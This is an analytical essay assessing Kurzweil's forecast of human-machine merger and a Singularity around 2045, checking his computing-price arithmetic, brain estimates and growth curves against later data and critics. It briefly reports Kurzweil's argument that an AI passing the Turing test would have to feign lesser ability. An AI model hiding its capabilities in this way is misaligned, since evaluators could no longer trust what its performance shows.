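# Human-machine merger and the 2045 Singularity: how the forecasts are made and what surveys, experts and past predictions say about them

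## What is predicted for 2045, and by whom

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for people to follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects it around 2045. He also expects people to merge with machines by connecting their brains directly to computers, so that most of their thinking eventually runs on hardware outside the skull. The forecast belongs to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Kurzweil has worked for years as a researcher at Google and now advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company.

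### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's timetable starts with 2029, the year by which he expects a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He first made this prediction in 1999 and repeats it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Alan Turing described the test in 1950 but didn't say how to run it. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. He argues that a program would have to appear less able than it is to pass, since instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. He therefore expects that an AI that passes will already be well beyond the best people in most fields.

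Kurzweil predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the same year. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On the radio program Science Friday, he used a stricter definition, a computer that can do anything a human can. Others use a looser one. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed AGI had in effect arrived.

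Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that within a decade simple brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) would affect daily life much as smartphones do. These devices read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or do both. For the 2030s he predicts a far more ambitious connection between computers in the cloud and the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. Nanobots, microscopic robots in the bloodstream, would make the connection. In an interview with *Worth* magazine, he described nanobots the size of blood cells in 2030. But in a 2024 interview that *PC Gamer* quotes, they are the size of molecules, thousands of times smaller, and enter the brain through its capillaries without surgery. By the time people have such links, he expects the nonbiological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

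On Kurzweil's timetable, people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. His books differ on whether that extension is itself the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and the questions and answers that go with it describe an intimate merger of people and technology, but call it "just the precursor". The Singularity would follow once machines able to redesign themselves were improving too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In 2024 he wrote that merging with AI, and the growth in intelligence that comes with it, "is what I mean by the Singularity". Anyone checking the forecast has to choose between these definitions. If AI systems in data centers began to improve themselves at a pace nobody could follow, but no one's brain was connected to them, the forecast would be correct under the 2005 definition but not the 2024 one.

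The size of the promised gain has also changed. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 he spoke of many millions, and his 2024 book keeps that figure. The two figures measure different things, so the smaller one is not necessarily a retreat. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the billion as the ratio of the computing power manufactured in a single year to the computing power Kurzweil ascribes to all living human brains combined. The later figure compares an extended mind with the biological brain inside it.

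The two figures are compatible. If a year's new hardware had a billion times the computing power of all human brains and were shared equally, each person would receive a billion times the power of one brain. If between a thousandth and a hundredth of that hardware were used to extend people's minds, each person would have a millionfold to ten-millionfold gain. Kurzweil has not always distinguished between the two quantities; he told WNYC Studios that the billionfold gain applies to the whole "human/machine civilization". More importantly, both figures count computations, and a person with a million times the computing power would not, for that reason alone, think a million times better.

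### Vinge's four routes and Altman's merge

Kurzweil took the term "Singularity" from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose definition did not require merger. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, after which the old models of the world no longer apply. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

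Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

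He had some sympathy for the interface route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably easier than building an AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. His list of amplification projects was broad, including direct links to the brain, mixed human and computer chess teams, better software for meetings, and the Internet. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer than AI, but by the end of the essay he was not sure that it would be.

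In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, or in which AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass people. He said most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075, and gave no date of his own. He argues for merging mainly on grounds of safety, because he expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict and thinks it would be better for them to become one team.

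It is much less clear what would count as merging. Altman wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres (2026) recalls in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that in 2016 Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it. Torres adds that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that offers to preserve brains for future uploading.

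### A scale of closeness

In the strict sense, merger means a lasting, two-way link between a person's brain and a computer that becomes part of how the person thinks. The word isn't useful if it covers both chatbots and uploaded brains, so the table sorts the usual candidates by how closely brain and machine work together.

| Degree of closeness | What connects brain and machine | Does it count as merger? |
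|---|---|---|
| Phone or chatbot | Eyes, ears, fingers and voice | No |
| Medical implant | Electrodes that restore a lost ability, such as hearing or control of a cursor | Not by itself; the device stands in for a damaged path |
| Implant in a healthy person | Similar electrodes, without a medical need | Only if signals run both ways and the person thinks with the device |
| High-bandwidth link to AI | A two-way channel fast enough for brain and AI to work on the same thought | Yes |
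| Emulation | Nothing; the computer runs the mind by itself | No; it replaces the brain instead of extending it |

The widest gap on this scale is between the medical implant and the high-bandwidth link, and Vinge gave rough figures for it in 1993. He wrote that a direct link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and that surgeons might not need to select the target neurons precisely. Connecting to the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. This link would use a channel the brain already has for seeing. Vinge called adding a fast channel to the existing ones "vastly more intractable", and the best he could suggest was to experiment on animal embryos, with the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming.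 Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s is of this harder kind because he wants the cloud to add layers to the neocortex.

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. Its advocates call it mind uploading when they expect the person to survive the transfer. In Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, billions of nanobots would scan the brain from inside, and people could then back up the result or run it on faster hardware. Emulation is often grouped with merger, but success with one would not establish the other, because a good two-way link between brain and computer doesn't require a complete model of the brain, and an emulation could run without a living user.

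Many writers set a much lower threshold for merger and say that using a phone already meets it. In an interview with Fortune (2013), Kurzweil called search engines and similar tools "brain extenders" and said that they are part of who we are. Asked in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) whether people can merge their brains with AI, he said that humans have already put language inside a machine, which is a way of expanding who we are. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merger had begun some years earlier, because phones, feeds and search engines were steering what people do, feel and think.

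If the merger began with the smartphone, it describes the present and leaves no prediction to test in 2045. Defining it this way also makes figures on phone ownership and chatbot use look like progress toward a brain link, on which they have no bearing. The argument for this definition is still a serious one, because it seems arbitrary to care whether a device that does the job of memory is inside or outside the skull.

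The low bar also doesn't fit what Kurzweil predicts. He told the podcast network TWiT that people will not "carry around a separate part" and that the technology will go inside the brain, so a phone wouldn't count. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more careful. It treats the merge as a spectrum but reserves the word for a step-change, something far more visceral than the tools people have known so far. That seems right, since a spectrum can still contain a large jump.

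### "The singularity is here"

In 2026 people similarly began to use the word Singularity more loosely. Kahn (2026) collected the statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and he repeated the claim in July in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Altman said on a podcast the same month that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses that interview alongside Kurzweil's older version of the Singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills".

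Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe (2026), told their investors in August that they had decided the Singularity began on January 1. They conceded that the term is fuzzy and defined it as "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge rise in the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's own service for founders had more than doubled. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he cited AI's growing ability to solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and that he expected science as a whole to speed up.

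AI is making real progress, and that same October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an AI model, on more than 370 open problems. When Shivam surveyed expert reactions in July 2026 for *AI singularity explained*, most experts doubted that AI's progress amounted to a Singularity, even in Vinge's sense. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only early signs of AI that improves itself.

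The dispute has limited bearing on the 2045 forecast because the speakers were talking about AI, science and business. Neither a new firm on Stripe's books nor a proof from an OpenAI model involves connecting a brain to a computer. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have both argued that people will eventually need to merge with computers, but that is a separate argument about what should come next. Their 2026 statements use the same word as Kurzweil, "singularity", but don't support his forecast of a merger.

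### Three claims to test

Kurzweil's forecast requires three things to happen by 2045. AI has to match people across most intellectual work and then pass them. Someone has to build a technology that connects a brain to that AI in both directions and is safe and fast enough for a person to think with. A large share of people also have to use it, because Kurzweil writes about what "we" will become, and a few thousand volunteers would not be enough to make his prediction true.

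The claims are linked in his account. He expects self-improving AI and nanotechnology to produce the merger in the 2030s and falling prices to spread it, since he thinks information technology starts out expensive and poor in quality and ends up almost free. Good news about AI should therefore raise one's confidence in the rest, though perhaps not by much. If, purely for illustration, there is a 95 percent chance of powerful AI by 2045, an even chance of a merging technology given that AI, and an even chance of mass use given that technology, then the chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24 percent. Making powerful AI certain would add only about one percentage point, because nearly all of the doubt is about the brain link and how many people would want it.

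## How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil gets the year 2045 from a calculation based on the price of computing. He estimates how much computing a human brain does, multiplies that by the number of people, and works out when the world will build a billion times that total in a single year. The numbers here are written as powers of ten, so 10¹⁶ is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.

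### The arithmetic

Kurzweil's calculation takes up about a page of his 2005 book. He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains, a generous figure for the world's population, perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. He also expected the world's yearly spending on computing to rise from somewhat over $100 billion to a trillion dollars by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending in the mid-2040s would buy a billion times the computing capacity of all ten billion brains.

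| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computing power built in that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil writes that the Singularity will not come in the early 2030s, because machines that only equal all human brains would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. He chooses 2045 because he expects machines to exceed all human brains a billionfold by then, which he considers profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the machines of the early 2030s would not already transform society. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, notes that he never explains why the threshold is a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

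The choice of threshold moves the date by years. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains the formula behind Kurzweil's projections. Under this formula, the computers produced in a single year reach a million times the power of all human brains in about 2042, a billion times in about 2049 and a trillion times in about 2055. The appendix states that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second "around the year 2049". For 2045 the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would make that year's new computers 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. The formula therefore reaches Kurzweil's billionfold threshold about four years after 2045. This is a small error in a forecast of this length, but it shows that 2045 is a rounded date for the mid-2040s.

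### The law of accelerating returns

The calculation depends on the price of computing falling at an accelerating rate. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In the table it rises a billionfold in about 13 years, which takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil thought the figure for the early 2030s might be 10²⁰ if specialized chips and idle machines on the internet were counted, in which case a doubling every eight months would be enough. By his own count, price-performance was doubling about once a year in 2005.

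Kurzweil expects the acceleration because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he writes that each generation of a technology helps people build the next, so progress is exponential. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips, for example. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Progress with any single method eventually levels off, following an S-shaped curve, but Kurzweil holds that a new method takes over each time. He counts five methods in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

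Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. It showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil derives this pattern from a small model in the appendix. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). He then adds spending, N, which grows exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and multiplies the rate of discovery by it. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.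 He fits a curve of this kind to the twentieth-century data, and its doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2005 to about 8 months by 2045.

The derivation depends on the assumption that doubling computing power doubles the rate of discovery. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But discoveries may also get harder to make. If the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of computing power, doubling the power speeds up discovery by 41 percent. With constant spending, knowledge then grows as the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. With exponentially growing spending, it grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. In the appendix, Kurzweil considers feedback stronger than in the basic model, but not weaker. The stronger feedback would send knowledge to infinity at a definite date, which he rejects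 because matter and energy are finite. The model alone therefore can't establish the acceleration, and the case for it depends on the price data.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ is an estimate of the computing power needed to do what the brain does, which is less than the power needed to simulate every cell. He takes three estimates for parts of the brain and scales each one up to the whole.

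The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. He judged from his experience of building robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that part of the retina, so the whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Lloyd Watts, who built simulations of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of its neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum implied 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to leave a margin. In 2001 he had reached nearly the same figure,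 2 × 10¹⁶, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than Kurzweil takes it to be, because each starts from a brain region that engineers understood well enough to imitate and assumes that the rest of the brain needs no more computation per gram or per neuron. None starts from language or planning. For copying a particular person's mind, where the details of individual neurons might matter, Kurzweil raises the figure to 10¹⁹ calculations per second. His 2024 book lowers the basic estimate to 10¹⁴, and in an interview for Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he spoke of needing about a trillion (10¹²) to match what people can do. These figures serve somewhat different purposes, but they differ by a factor of up to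 ten million.

In 2005 he argued that such differences hardly matter. An estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about 21. These figures hold if the price-performance of computing doubles every ten months or faster. If it doubles every 1.7 years, the delays are 17 and 51 years. A lower estimate would make his date easier to meet. With 10¹⁴ per brain, his formula reaches the billionfold mark in 2044.

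### What has happened to prices

Kurzweil's 2024 book updates the chart. In 1939 a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations per second; by 2023 it bought about 130 billion. It therefore doubled about 54 times in 84 years, or once every 19 months. (The "75-quadrillionfold" increase he sometimes quotes corresponds to a later figure of half a trillion, given in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*.) Kurzweil writes that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and he concludes that the Singularity is still on schedule.

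An 11,200-fold gain is far below the roughly 220,000-fold gain that Kurzweil's formula predicted for 2005 to 2023. The formula also predicted that $1,000 would buy computing power of 10¹⁶ in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the actual figure in Kurzweil's own data was about a hundred times lower.

The shape of the chart is a bigger problem for him than the shortfall. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, Kurzweil called his data "an absolute straight line" and said that computing had improved by the same amount every year for 80 years. The chart is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means a constant doubling time. In 2001 he argued that the line bends upward. If it is straight and the average pace since 1939 continues, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2084.

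Other data fit the straight line better. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus built his own long series and found only small gains in the century before World War II, then a sharp acceleration, then average growth of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. That rate means a doubling every 19 months, the same as on Kurzweil's recent chart. Much of the upward bend that Kurzweil saw in the twentieth century may therefore reflect a single break around the time of the first electronic computers.

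The best figures for recent years come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. But a longer comparison gives a similar pace. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

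There is some evidence of acceleration in a different quantity, the world's total computing capacity. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that it grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Extending this series to the mid-2040s would give about the 10³⁵ that Kurzweil needs. But total capacity grows when people buy more computers as well as when computers get cheaper, and the series ends in 2007.

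According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025, a unit that gives calculations on longer numbers more weight. Dividing by eight, for the 8-bit numbers common in AI, gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000. This somewhat overstates what $1,000 buys in practice, because it is a theoretical peak and the price covers only the chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that such prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing, which makes a chip's peak speed increasingly hard to use. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory doubles only about every four years.

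If $1,000 buys about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2026, it would have to buy a trillion times as many by 2045. That is about 40 doublings in 19 years.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth by 2045 | $1,000 buys in 2045 | Year it buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months | Needed for 2045 | 1,000,000,000,000-fold | 10²⁶ | 2045 |
| 1.4 years | Fast end of Epoch AI's range | 12,000-fold | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2082 |
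| 1.7 years | Epoch AI's central estimate | 2,300-fold | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2094 |
| 2 years | Round figure for comparison | 700-fold | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2106 |
| 2.3 years | Slow end of Epoch AI's range | 300-fold | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2118 |

At Epoch AI's central rate, a trillion dollars would buy about 2.3 × 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045, roughly twice the capacity of all human brains on Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. This is close to what he predicted for the early 2030s, and he said explicitly that it would not be the Singularity. It is about 400 million times lower than his forecast for 2045, so spending ten trillion dollars a year, which would raise it tenfold, wouldn't close the gap.

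Some critics err in the other direction and predict too little growth. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as the likely range for 2045, but even 10¹⁶ would mean the doubling time had lengthened to nearly three years. That could happen, but the recent data show no sign of it.

### The reply from software

Kurzweil's defenders can answer that hardware prices leave out software. A better program gets the same result from fewer operations, so computing can become more useful without better chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in AI improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of performance with about a sixth of the computation needed a year earlier.

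Over 19 years, sixfold annual gains multiply to about 600 trillion. Combined with a 2,300-fold gain in hardware, they would make a dollar of computing about 10¹⁸ times as effective by 2045, a million times the trillionfold gain Kurzweil needs. They would reach that trillionfold gain in about 2039. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) reports an even steeper trend in prices, with the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 percent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. That trend already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the hardware gain would count the same improvement twice, but by itself it would give a trillionfold gain in about 11 years.

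Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. This helps explain why AI models could solve open problems in mathematics in 2026, when $1,000 bought only a few percent of the computing that Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. The hardware shortfall is therefore a poor reason to doubt that powerful AI will arrive before 2045, and the price chart, which Kurzweil calls his main graph, was not a very good guide to AI's timing.

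It is unclear whether software gains can make the 2045 calculation work, because extrapolating a sixfold annual gain for 19 years gives absurd results. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Nineteen years of sixfold gains would cut that by a factor of about 600 trillion, so in 2045 a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, which a dollar's worth of the chips sold in 2025 could perform in about one second. That is too few operations to read a trillion words even once. Someone may find a method that learns from far less text, as children do, but the trend has to flatten at some unknown point.

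There is also a risk of counting the same gain twice, because Moravec's 100 instructions per detection already describe an efficient program for the retina's job. Finding a way to train language models with less computing power doesn't show that a computer could do that job in 17 instructions. Efficiency estimates measure how little computing power developers need to repeat existing results, so a sixfold saving doesn't imply a mind six times as capable. Hardware and software are not fully independent, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so slower growth in hardware could slow progress in algorithms too.

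### Allen and Greaves on the brain

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves raised a different objection to the forecast in MIT Technology Review, arguing that faster computers would not produce the knowledge needed to program them. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so people must either understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. But in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves observe that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so that understanding its structure is "getting harder as we learn more". They called this the complexity brake.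 It would weaken the feedback in Kurzweil's model, a case his appendix leaves out.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay, had ignored the arguments in the 2005 book and had apparently not read it.

The book does contain two arguments relevant to the brake. One is that engineers can reproduce what an organ does without reproducing its parts, as with a device that regulates insulin like the pancreas but doesn't simulate each of its cells. The other is that neuroscience is also growing exponentially, with the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases doubling about once a year. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, repeats the claim and adds that "the brain is not of infinite complexity". He considered 30 years a conservative estimate for completing a map of the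 brain, with mathematical models of every region.

The argument from scanners is weak because sharper images and larger databases do not by themselves explain how the brain works. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never compares, in years, the pace of software with that of hardware, and that settling the dispute would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

The argument from function has held up much better. Today's AI systems learn from text and other data, and their developers did not first need a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves listed three routes to human-level AI, and one of them, creating something from scratch, has proved far more viable than they expected. The complexity brake is now a much weaker objection to powerful AI by 2045.

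The objection still applies to human-machine merger. Programmers can build a system that proves theorems without knowing how the neocortex represents ideas, but engineers would need to know this to pass ideas between that system and a living neocortex, unless the brain can learn to interpret the new signals by itself. The success of AI built without brain science is little evidence of how soon anyone will have that knowledge.

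### No step for the brain link

Kurzweil's calculation compares computers with brains but contains no step that connects them. He treats more computing power as greater human intelligence by calling what the world builds each year the "nonbiological portion of our intelligence". Every chip counts toward the total, whether it works with someone's brain or sits in a data center, so the result would be 2045 even if nobody had a brain implant. The calculation therefore leaves out the merger, although Kurzweil's 2005 book describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "through merger with its nonbiological form" and his 2024 book also equates it with merging. The omission would be tolerable under Vinge's definition, which required only the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

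When Bessemer's Talia Goldberg asked Kurzweil what most limits a connection between the neocortex and the cloud, he answered "Bandwidth", the rate at which signals can pass between the two. He called Neuralink's implants very slow, but said that only the top layer of the neocortex needs connecting and that the bandwidth will be sufficient by the early 2030s. To forecast this connection the way he forecasts computing, he would need to estimate how much bandwidth a merger requires, show how fast bandwidth is growing, and calculate when there will be enough. His formula has variables for computing power, knowledge of how to build computers, and spending on them, but none for bandwidth or the safety of putting a device in a healthy brain.

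Kurzweil also gives no estimate of how many people would accept a device inside their heads. The trillion dollars a year in his calculation is money spent on computers. He argues for adoption with an analogy that may turn out to be right, telling Science Friday that people 20 years earlier hadn't expected to carry phones everywhere either.

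## Whether long-run growth curves point to a singularity

Kurzweil's record of computer prices goes back about a century. Another of his charts goes back ten billion years and shows the major turning points of history coming faster and faster. Other researchers have fitted curves to world population and economic output. Some of these curves rise to infinity in the 2020s, which looks like independent support for a Singularity.

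### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* notes that Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it applies when growth becomes infinite. A quantity that grows exponentially, in proportion to its size (dN/dt = aN), follows the formula N = N₀e^(at). It always takes the same time to double, and it is finite on every date, however large it gets.

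In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to size. The equation is dN/dt = aN², and its solution is N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the date on which the denominator reaches zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the table, two quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Years elapsed | Exponential, 2^(t/10) | Hyperbolic, 20/(20 − t) |
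|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | Infinite |

The two curves never differ by more than about 6 percent during the first ten years, so someone with slightly noisy data from that decade couldn't tell them apart.

Kurzweil's double exponential outgrows an ordinary exponential, but it never becomes infinite either, so his 2045 isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense.

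### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in the journal Science that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of its size covering about 2,000 years. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards and grows faster, whereas biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth.

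They wrote this as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k) and estimated k from the data as 0.99, almost exactly the value of 1 that gives a hyperbola. The estimated date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. The exact day was therefore partly a joke, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that some commentators took the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek. But the curve fit the data with a typical error of about 7 percent.

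Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, uses a rounded version, N = 215/(2027 − t), where N is world population in billions and t is the year. The formula gives one billion people in 1812, two billion in 1919 and four billion in 1973, all within about eight years of the actual dates. It then gives eight billion in 2000, which the world reached only in 2022, and 16 billion in 2013.

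When growth left the curve depends on what one measures. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of publication. Population itself took much longer to fall below the fitted curve. It was still somewhat above it when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it ahead even in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind at around that time. For 2020, the original equation gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual population.

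The break came from falling birth rates, not famine or lack of space. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food production had driven population growth by keeping more children alive. As more children survived, parents had fewer of them, especially once contraception spread and people moved to cities. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations projects that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster's group had assumed that population would keep growing faster as humanity became more capable, but this stopped being true very soon after they wrote.

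### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains several versions of a chart that plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. The version Korotayev analyzes has 27 milestones and uses logarithmic scales on both axes. It starts with the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago and of life four billion years ago. Later milestones include multicellular life at one billion years ago, the first mammals at 210 million, stone tools at 2.2 million and agriculture at 11,000. The last are the Industrial Revolution, modern physics, the transistor and the Internet. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

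The milestones came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had assembled 13 lists of turning points from scientific sources in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complains that Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources when two of the lists were not independent. One had arrived without dates, which Modis supplied, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average of 13 of the others. Only Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Most of the rest came from specialists who concentrated on their own fields.

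A more basic objection is that people choose milestones with hindsight and divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. Modis's list has separate entries for the transistor and the Internet, 45 years apart, but only one entry for the billion years that began with the first complex cells. A historian 10,000 years from now might count everything from the steam engine to AI as one event.

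This habit can produce a straight line by itself. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, because each seems about as important as the last. The gap after each event is then half the event's age, so the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day, whatever century the list-maker lives in. Modis's milestones come close to this pattern. The first 26 run from ten billion years ago to 50 years ago, and on average each is a little less than half as old as the one before. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since early people made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, but the chart can't show how much of it comes from hindsight.

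### Korotayev's hyperbola

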